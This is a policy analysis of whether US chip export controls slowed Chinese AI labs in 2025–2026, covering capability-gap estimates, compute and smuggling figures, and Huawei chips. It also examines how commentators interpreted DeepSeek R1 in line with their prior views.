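| Keep DeepSeek off government devices | Many people started using the app | China would demand the data, or alter the model, in ways that matter |
| Make China self-reliant | Chinese engineers can come close to the frontier | They can do so without foreign chips |

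Most of the disagreement is in the third column, and the same news can push two people further apart if they fill it in differently. Suppose that dropping a safety measure would gain an American company two months, raise the chance of a lasting American lead by 3 percentage points, and raise the chance of a catastrophic accident by 1 point. Dropping it is then worthwhile only if losing the lead would be more than a third as bad as the accident. Someone who believes in lasting leads will value each month more when a rival is closer, and so might raise the 3 to a 5. But to someone who thinks that every lead disappears within months, R1 is further evidence that the figure is close to zero and that the company would be accepting the extra danger for almost nothing.

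## Whether chip limits held Chinese labs back, 2025 to 2026

The arguments for racing China and for building a lead to use for safety work both assumed that American policy could change the size of that lead. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to test the forecasts of early 2025. Chinese companies still had far less compute than American ones, but their best models remained only months behind. It is hard to say how much of this the export controls caused, partly because the US government kept changing its policy.

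### American policy after January 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped them. Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration reversed this decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

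In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, if the government got 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for deciding licences case by case. Within eight months the government had gone from banning a slow chip to licensing one with nearly seven times its computing performance.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Sales on that scale do not seem to have happened. Nvidia left data-centre chips for China out of its revenue forecast for the quarter ending October 2026.

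The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce another restriction, the AI Diffusion Rule, which OpenAI had wanted the government to revise and keep. In June 2026, news reports said that the administration had decided not to add DeepSeek to the list of buyers that American suppliers need a licence to sell to.

Renting was a larger gap. Chinese companies could still legally use the best American chips in foreign data centres. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced a rule to stop this, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, it took effect on 19 November and made four main changes:

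- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this threshold have 90 days to get a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
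- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip does not count as a restricted data-centre chip, if a company without US approval designed it.
- The new rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

An H100 or H800 scores about 15,800, so the threshold for rented computing equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the threshold, but used only 512 for the reinforcement learning that produced R1. If DeepSeek had rented the chips abroad, the rule would have covered V3's training run but not R1's.

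Enforcement was also uneven. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Investigators looked into whether its chips had reached China, which the company denies, according to *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau. The department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its restricted list on 23 November, after the story became public.

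The deadline for existing rentals is 17 February 2027, so the rule cannot have affected any model released by December 2026. All the evidence so far comes from a period when Chinese companies could rent restricted chips and the government sometimes allowed them to buy fairly good ones.

### How many months behind

Estimates of the capability gap in 2026 range from about two months to 18. They differ because they measure different models on different tests.

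The smallest estimates of the gap come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. By this method, R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's preview of o1 at its release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026.

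A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model for 12 days before it published the weights. The gap was 52 days if counted from the day customers could first use the model. Willison noted that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

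Epoch AI found a slightly larger gap on its own general index, an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap is wider on cybersecurity tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in October 2026, that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

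METR, an American research group, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. That model, Kimi K2, could complete tasks of about an hour with a 50% success rate, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier.

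| Source | Date | Model or models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at release | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Raschka, a month later | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 on average |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
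| METR, length of task | November 2025 | Kimi K2 | About 9 |
| Liang, reportedly | Mid-2026 | DeepSeek's own models | 12 to 18 |

All but the last row compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese, though some Chinese companies may have better models that they keep closed. Public comparisons probably understate the American lead, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released and, as Raschka warned, may have reached a given score earlier in private.

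Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that judging all models by one set is a mistake. They thought that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Their dismissal of R1 is too sweeping, but it fits the other evidence, which suggests that the gap has narrowed since January 2025. The institute's cybersecurity tests had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025.

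### What Liang reportedly told investors

In July 2024, Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He apparently told investors much the same two years later, according to meeting minutes that leaked in July 2026. The meeting was part of DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed in late May. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed that the minutes were authentic when Zhang reported on them for the business news service Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

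According to Zhang, Liang told the investors that differences in talent, models and applications could all "be attributed to differences in computing power resources". In a longer text published by the Chinese news site Jiemian, he says Chinese researchers are as able as American ones but learn less, because a shortage of chips means they can run fewer experiments. He also says DeepSeek believes in training ever larger models and only a lack of compute prevents it. He says Chinese companies have never got far enough with this approach to find out whether it has reached its limits, as people in Silicon Valley might think.

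Liang estimated that the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the most advanced Chinese ones. V3 had 37 billion. He said that DeepSeek could not train a model of the American size even if it spent all the new money on compute. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power, and hoped to reduce the gap to between three and six months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gave Liang's estimate as six to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole. That range would allow for other Chinese companies being ahead of DeepSeek, and the indices suggest that some were by 2026.

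Even if the minutes are genuine, Liang's statement calls for caution, because he was raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), and a founder who wants money for chips has a motive to say that chips are all he lacks. But he was also the largest investor in the round, with 20 billion yuan of his own, and telling other investors that his company is more than a year behind would not normally attract them. In January 2026, months before the leak, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described a similarly sober mood among people in the Chinese industry.

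Liang's figure for DeepSeek's own chips is harder to accept. He reportedly said that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and that most of them had arrived in the previous two months. If so, it had fewer than 10,000 before that, less than half the number of H100s and H800s that Patel and colleagues had estimated in January 2025. Perhaps they overestimated, or most of those chips belonged to High-Flyer. Liang may also have left out chips that DeepSeek was not supposed to have.

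He blamed a lack of money as well as the controls, though he had not blamed money in 2024. He said China invested less than the United States and spread the money across too many companies, while the United States concentrated its resources in three. DeepSeek could not afford high-quality training data on the American scale, so half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves.

### How much compute reached China

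Chinese companies get compute by buying chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, by importing Nvidia chips legally or illegally, and by renting chips abroad. Nobody has a reliable total. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This measure ignores memory and software, so it overrates chips that have high peak speeds but are hard to use.

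The most detailed estimate for domestic chips covers one site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building. They used the count to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, then worked out which Huawei chips would have been on sale in time to fill the racks. Coloured "ghosts" on the cooling fans in some images showed that the fans were turning and the buildings were in use.

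Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is probably one of the largest AI sites in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

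According to the same entry, the site has cost $6.4 billion so far. If DeepSeek had spent its whole $7.4 billion funding round on a similar site, it would have got about 94,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power. Liang's remark that the money would not be enough is therefore believable. The effects of the controls and of limited money are also hard to separate, because the controls are part of the reason computing is so expensive in China.

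The largest estimate of smuggled and diverted chips comes from SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Part of its evidence is public trade data, in which China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. The figures differ because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first ships them, so a server sent from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in China's figure.

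Such a difference does not prove smuggling, since the trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices and found that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. They put the total at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

$11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server holds eight chips and draws about 14 kilowatts, like Nvidia's recent models, together they hold 220,000 chips and draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The public trade figures for 2026 can therefore account for only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

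Even the smaller figure matters for Amodei's argument that a buyer would struggle to hide $10 billion of purchases or smuggle a million chips. If Nanos and colleagues are right, Chinese buyers together brought in more than $10 billion worth in one year, and hid it poorly enough that the shipments appear in customs statistics. The full 1.5 gigawatts could run more than a million H100s. Amodei was writing about a single company's purchases, which are harder to hide than many small ones, but his confidence in physical limits now looks misplaced.

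Rented compute may be nearly as large. The Russian trade site ServerNews, summarizing a South China Morning Post report in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put Chinese access to foreign cloud computing at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast dates from October, before the new rule.

Rented and diverted chips together could come to more than two million H100s, and the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 add roughly 690,000. Amodei's test was whether China could get millions of chips, by which he meant millions for building one extremely capable AI. By this crude sum China had millions, but they were spread over many companies and used largely to serve customers.

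Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of 7 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at 9 to 1.

### Huawei as a substitute for Nvidia

Critics of the controls had predicted that the restrictions would push China to make its own chips, and China is now making them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to be used for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company,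 says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined this claim and several others.

Developers can switch to new chips more easily for running models than for training them, because each request needs only a few machines and a failure affects only a few users. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because Chinese software was bug-prone and poorly documented. According to the minutes, Liang was more optimistic. He thought that Huawei's newest systems matched Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance and price, that AI's ability to write code was eroding Nvidia's software advantage, and that most of the remaining software problems would be gone within a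 year. He saw production capacity as the main limit.

Outside estimates also point to production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly a 25th as much total compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate is much lower: even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. The two estimates differ about eightfold, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

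Much of Huawei's difficulty comes from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories make more. Over the same period, it expected Nvidia's chips to go from nearly 3 times to 9 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. So Huawei will probably solve much of its memory shortage while its chips fall further behind in speed, because it cannot buy the equipment for the most advanced manufacturing.

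These figures support both sides of the argument about self-reliance. Huawei makes far more AI chips than it did before the controls, and DeepSeek now has a reason to make them work well. But Huawei designed the first Ascend chips years before October 2022, and Beijing wanted domestic chips in any case. Rhodium Group describes China as trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, so part of the shortage is now China's own choice. The controls probably sped up the move to domestic chips, though nobody has measured by how much.

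### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated how the compute gap would change until 2030 under two American policies. It measured the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the lenient scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027, then shrinks. In the strict scenario, the US government enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which raises the 2027 gap from 6 to 12 times. The result in 2030 also depends on how well China's own chip production grows.

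A gap in compute can be translated into a rough gap in months. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given model fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and China's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Bogaart and colleagues give for new capacity worldwide. Chinese companies can then do ten times as much each year, and

months behind = 12 × log₁₀(compute gap)

| American policy | Chinese chip production | Compute gap in 2030 | Months behind |
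|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Grows well | 3 times | 6 |
| Lenient | Grows slowly | 5 times | 8 |
| Strict | Grows well | 5 times | 8 |
| Strict | Grows slowly | 17 times | 15 |

The compute gaps are Rhodium Group's, and the lags in months are calculated with the formula. The formula assumes that each country spends the same share of its compute on its best model, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But it suggests that even the strictest policy would leave China little more than a year behind, in line with Allen's limit of a year or two. Strict enforcement would more than triple the compute gap if Chinese production grew slowly, but increase it by only about two thirds if it grew well. A gap of 5 times in 2030 could therefore result from lenient rules and a weak Chinese chip industry, or from strict rules and a strong one.

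Rhodium Group thought a "muddled path" between the two scenarios was more likely than either one, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House would keep the government from committing to either. The record since April 2025 makes that easy to believe.

For 2026 the formula predicts a larger gap than the indices show. A sevenfold compute gap implies a lag of about 10 months, but the best Chinese models were only three or four months behind on general tests, which is the lag the formula predicts for developers with half the Americans' compute. Liang's figures fit the formula much better, since a twentieth of the compute implies 16 months and he said 12 to 18.

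Several things could have made the measured gap smaller. Chinese companies may train on the outputs of American models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have alleged. American companies may use more of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, or hold their best models back. The general indices may not measure abilities that need very large models, which would explain why the gap is wider on cybersecurity.

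### The forecasts of early 2025

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, published in spring 2025, Heim expected China to match American models within the year while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute.

| Forecast | Who made it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's disadvantage in chips will grow greatly | Amodei | Supported. He had put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major American companies; Liang reportedly put it at a twentieth |
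| Several companies can make good reasoning models only for a short time | Amodei | Not borne out. At release, K3.1 Pro was half as far behind as R1 had been |
| The capability gap could widen once Americans train on Blackwell chips | Ball | It narrowed on the general index and on the institute's cybersecurity tests |
| The American lead will not exceed a year or two | Allen | Correct on every measure |
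| China will have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two | Allen | Nearly. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of the 910B and 910C after one year |
| Chinese companies will struggle to serve many users | Heim and Huang, Atalan | Partly. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026 |
| China will match American models in 2025 but have less compute | Heim | Right about compute. The best Chinese models were still some months behind |

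Supporters of the controls were mostly right about chips but mostly wrong about models. Villasenor expected other Chinese companies to find more efficient methods, and the releases of 2025 and 2026 support his prediction, although they do not show that chip scarcity was the reason. Amodei could answer that he had asked for well-enforced controls and a ban on the H20, and that neither was in place for long.

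### Controls that work and controls that leak

Chinese companies were short of compute. Their founders complained about it, customers had to wait, and some buyers paid smugglers. All of this would have happened if the chip controls worked, but also if they leaked so badly that they hardly mattered, because Chinese companies have less money to spend.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese labs' shortage of compute to both export controls and smaller budgets. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. On those budgets, Alibaba would still have bought far fewer chips than Microsoft without any controls. But Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought whatever chips it wanted, so the controls may also have affected its budget.

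The quality of Chinese models is no better as a test of the chip limits. A small gap could mean that restricted chips got through, that Chinese engineers did more with less, or that anyone with moderate compute can easily copy the leader. Factors other than chips also matter, as Amazon's Ergo shows. Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia makes and has an enormous budget, but Raschka found its best open-weight model 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 for Moonshot's. Amazon may not have tried as hard as Moonshot to lead in open models, but its access to chips was still not enough to put it ahead.

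The November 2026 rule allows a better test because it affects Chinese companies differently. Some rely heavily on chips they rent abroad, while others mostly use chips in China. If the companies that rent fall behind the others after February 2027, with smaller training runs and later releases, that would be good evidence that losing access to chips slows a lab down. If they keep pace, either they have found another supply or the last few thousand chips matter less than both sides assume. Satellite images and export licences might distinguish these explanations.

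This test requires knowing which companies rent compute, how much they rent and from whom. ChinaTalk argued that the government cannot know how China uses American compute without a scheme that makes cloud companies identify their customers. The test would also fail if the renters switched to smuggled chips or if the government stopped enforcing the rule. Nanos and colleagues had already noted that Chinese companies could also avoid the rule by legally building data centres in the United States and using them from home.

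A consistent record of what Chinese companies pay for restricted servers, compared with the American price for the same servers, would also be better evidence of the controls' effect than another comparison of benchmark scores. If the servers cost Chinese buyers 50% more, the controls would work like a 50% tax, and a company with a fixed budget would get two thirds of the compute it could otherwise afford. By the formula above, that would put it about two months further behind. If the extra cost were 10%, the delay would be about two weeks. If no buyer could find the chips at any price, the controls would be working as intended.

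## Whether people read the release through what they already believed

Two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, Amodei called in the Wall Street Journal for strong export controls. Nine days after the release, he wrote that R1 had made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Villasenor concluded the same day that the controls might be helping China. Brookings published his article, and had published a sceptical commentary on the controls four months earlier. If most commentators came to hold their old opinions more strongly, their disagreement is weaker evidence about R1 than it seemed in January 2025.

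### Positions before and after the release

Amodei wrote the Wall Street Journal article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science by 2027, and saw a chance for the new administration to establish a "historic advantage". Amodei's essay on DeepSeek quoted their passage on the weakness of Huawei's chips, so he was openly continuing an earlier argument. He has kept to it since. Anthropic called strict export controls crucial in July 2025, and EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported in December 2026 that Amodei still opposed selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment.

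Brookings has been about as consistent, but its commentaries have given different reasons over time. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) argued that smuggling and rented computing made the rules leaky. It also warned that extending them to rented computing could damage American universities, where more than 70% of graduate students in electrical engineering and computer science are foreign nationals. In January 2025 Villasenor repeated the points about smuggling and renting and added a "more fundamental" one, that scarcity fosters innovation. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) then argued that a shortage of American chips would make China invest more in Huawei. Huawei's phones and other devices are already common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, so buyers there might choose its data-centre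 chips too.

The three commentaries appeared within eleven months and gave different main reasons for much the same conclusion. The conclusion may have come before the reasons, or events may have kept providing new ones. The last commentary was also more moderate than a call to lift the controls, since it recommended that Nvidia sell China highly capable chips but not the best ones.

Nvidia's position has an obvious commercial explanation. Mueller wrote in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (November 2026) that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for years that the controls harm American leadership in technology. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reposted as *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), Huang said it was good news when a Chinese model ran best on American hardware. He said it would be "a horrible outcome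 for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

Others had also written about these issues before R1. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance in it, and that governments should let open models spread freely. Heim, who wrote RAND's commentary on R1 with Lin, had co-written a 2024 paper on compute as a tool for governing AI.

| Holder | Position before 20 January 2025 | Stake | Reading of R1 | Later position |
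|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Strong export controls | Competes with DeepSeek | The controls work and matter more than before | Same in December 2026 |
| Villasenor, Brookings | Brookings had called the controls leaky | Brookings takes donations from technology companies | The controls may speed China up | Brookings still opposed strict limits in August 2025 |
| Nvidia | The controls harm American leadership | Sells the chips | DeepSeek obeyed the rules | Same, but Huang accepts some limits |
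| OpenAI | Closed models, light federal rules | Sells access to closed models | The American lead is narrow, so relieve companies of state laws | Released open-weight models in August 2025 |
| LeCun, then at Meta | Open models | Meta published its Llama models | Open models are overtaking closed ones | Has left Meta, still favours open models |
| Andreessen | Beat China and leave open models alone | Invests in AI start-ups | A breakthrough, a gift to the world and a Sputnik moment | His partner Rampell argued for open models and light rules |
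| Lin and Heim, RAND | Compute is a useful lever for governing AI | Research institute that works largely for the US government | Close the gaps in the controls | Heim expected China to match American models but not American compute |
| People's Daily | Self-reliance, no chip restrictions | Communist Party newspaper | A rising China shares its technology | Same in July 2026 |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Closed models will stay ahead | Sold a closed model | Opening good models helps them spread | Baidu opened its Ernie 4.5 model in June 2025 |

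Seven of the nine kept their earlier conclusions, though Nvidia softened its own. The other two, OpenAI and Baidu, changed their minds about open models but not about China or chips.

The table can't show whether belief or interest made people consistent, because in most rows both favor the same reading. Brookings and RAND are the best cases for separating the two. Brookings' donors include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips. If Allen was right that every chip kept from China went to another customer, freer sales to China would have left these donors with fewer. Villasenor's reading therefore doesn't follow from the donors' interest in chips, although his call for light regulation would suit them. RAND sells neither chips nor models, yet its researchers were as consistent as Amodei, so people evidently did not need a commercial stake to read R1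 in line with what they had said before.

The table probably overstates how consistent people's views were in general. Journalists and think tanks look for commentators with known positions, who are the least likely to change their minds. Somebody who had no opinion about export controls in December 2024 and formed one in February 2025 would seldom have published anything on the subject at either time.

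Public statements can also differ from beliefs. When people cite a news event against a policy, the policy's advocates have to respond, whether or not the event changed their minds. Amodei's essay focused on whether DeepSeek's releases undermined the case he had made a few weeks earlier. An advocate with that purpose will stay consistent in public even if the news troubles him in private.

### Who changed their minds

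Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, is the clearest example of a reversal. In April 2024 he said that open models would fall further behind closed ones. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its next major model, and Li told investors that the company had learned from DeepSeek how much opening the best models could increase their adoption. Unlike most people in this debate, he named both the view he had dropped and the event that changed his mind.

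Altman partly changed his position. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January 2025, he wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority. In August, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. It kept its strongest models closed, so the change was smaller than his remark suggested.

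Both reversals suited the companies that made them, since developers were turning to a free Chinese model and an open alternative might win some of them back. Commercial pressure may also explain why people changed their minds about open models more readily than about export controls. A company that misjudges what developers want loses customers within months, but a commentator can be wrong about export controls for much longer because nobody can observe what China would have built without them.

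Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 that DeepSeek had changed her view of where China's best researchers work. She had held the stereotype that they tend to end up in the United States, but DeepSeek had hired mostly from Chinese universities.

Other parts of Zhou's interview fit her earlier work, which often complicates the story of a contest between two countries. She had read posts on X by DeepSeek's researchers, who were discussing technical problems with researchers at American companies. She thought they saw R1 mainly as a scientific result and wanted their peers to see what they could do. Zhou also accepted that R1 challenged the idea that better models need more chips, but she said DeepSeek's early stockpile of Nvidia chips had powered its first research. The two sides of the argument about export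 controls usually made these points separately.

Some people who had agreed before R1 also interpreted it differently. In 2023, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued together that Chinese language models were well behind and that regulating AI would not make America lose its lead. After R1, Ding called export controls ineffective, while Toner told Fortune (2025) that the United States should make sure they worked and enforce them as intended.

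Toner acknowledged that the United States had "paid the price" for the controls by alerting China to the strategic value of chips and by giving suppliers everywhere a reason to avoid American parts. Villasenor cited similar drawbacks in arguing for looser rules. Toner's point is stronger for drawbacks that looser rules would not undo, such as China's new alertness, than for those that continue, such as suppliers' reasons to avoid American parts.

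The US government changed its position more often than any of these people. The August 2025 Brookings commentary describes the April 2025 restrictions on the H20 as a response to R1. The administration reversed them in July, after Huang met Trump. Little new evidence about the controls had appeared in those three months, so lobbying and trade talks are more likely to explain the reversal than a new reading of DeepSeek.

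Huang has also shifted his position, though under pressure. In December 2026, Congress questioned him behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours about Nvidia's business with China. According to Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), he acknowledged that the government should not permit every sale.

### What studies of the coverage measured

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in news coverage. One content analysis compared 27 English-language articles about DeepSeek, 14 from Chinese outlets and 13 from Western ones. Software labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

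| | Chinese outlets | Western outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 490 | 549 |
| Positive | 18% | 8% |
| Neutral | 65% | 66% |
| Negative | 17% | 27% |

The positive passages in Chinese articles were mostly about innovation, self-reliance and global leadership. Western articles contained praise for efficiency and concern about markets, security and geopolitical tension. One Chinese article quoted Andreessen's praise for R1, which he had posted alongside his warning to Americans about a Sputnik moment.

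The difference is in the expected direction but small. The association between an outlet's origin and its tone was 0.18 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and about two thirds of the sentences on each side were neutral. The significance test also treated the 1,039 sentences as independent, although they came from only 27 articles, so a few unusually negative articles could produce much of the gap.

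The software measured the tone of each sentence, not the writer's opinion of DeepSeek. "Nvidia lost $590 billion in a day" counts as negative even if the writer admires R1. American investors lost money that week, and Chinese readers had a national success to enjoy, so some difference in tone would have appeared even if every journalist had been neutral. The study also has no comparison with coverage before the release, so it can't show whether R1 changed how either group of outlets wrote about Chinese technology.

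Lupano (2025) compared coverage on People's Daily's Chinese website with coverage in its Italian-language edition. Both presented China as a rising power, a cooperative member of the Global South, and a formerly marginalised nation that wanted recognition. These roles suit different audiences, and Lupano read them as an attempt to improve China's global image while keeping the support of developing countries. The newspaper could have covered R1 without combining these roles, though a cheap, free Chinese model fits all three unusually well.

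Chinese state media also accused the West of letting prejudice shape its view of R1. *Innovation or 'theft'?*, a commentary from the state broadcaster CGTN, complained that Western media and politicians judged Chinese AI by its origin instead of its performance and made accusations without enough evidence. The complaint about evidence was fair when OpenAI first spoke of distillation in January 2025. But OpenAI had complained of a breach of its terms of service, and CGTN did not address that. It argued that distillation is a common engineering method, which is true, and that it does not copy source code, which OpenAI had not alleged.

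The Bluesky study by Huynh and colleagues measured attention rather than opinion, though its choice of communities might have helped show how prior attitudes affected people's readings. Two of its seventeen communities were activists with opposite attitudes to AI, 349 users in favour and 588 against, and two more were artists who use AI and artists who reject it. The researchers identified all of them through lists of recommended accounts that users had made for other reasons. But they searched only for the company's name, so their data do not distinguish posts celebrating R1 from posts denouncing it.

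Their method separates two ways attention can spread. Users may react directly to the news, or they may start posting because accounts they follow are posting. Communities that reacted strongly to the news did not always spread the topic strongly among their members. This matters because people who hear of R1 mainly through friends also hear their friends' interpretation, which leaves them less room to form their own than if they had read the news first.

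The study also shows that R1's release caused the largest spike in posts about any of five AI model families between January 2025 and August 2026. Posts about DeepSeek then fell to a low, steady level and never rose comparably again. Many people who formed an impression in the last week of January probably never revisited it, so DeepSeek's disclosures in September 2025 would have reached only a fraction of the original audience.

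Neither the content analysis nor the Bluesky study recorded the same people's opinions before and after the release. A good test would have been to ask a sample of people in December 2024, and again in February, how likely they thought it was that the controls were working. Without such data, the evidence that earlier beliefs shaped how people interpreted the release comes mainly from individual records like those in the table.

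### Biased assimilation

Those records are consistent with earlier research in psychology. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment with 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The students thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted, and found more faults in the other. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups reported holding their original views more strongly.

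Lord, Ross and Lepper called this biased assimilation. People apply a stricter standard to evidence they dislike, so mixed evidence seems to support what they already thought. A known weakness of the experiment is that the students judged for themselves how much their views had changed. People may report that their conviction grew more than a comparison of their answers before and after would show.

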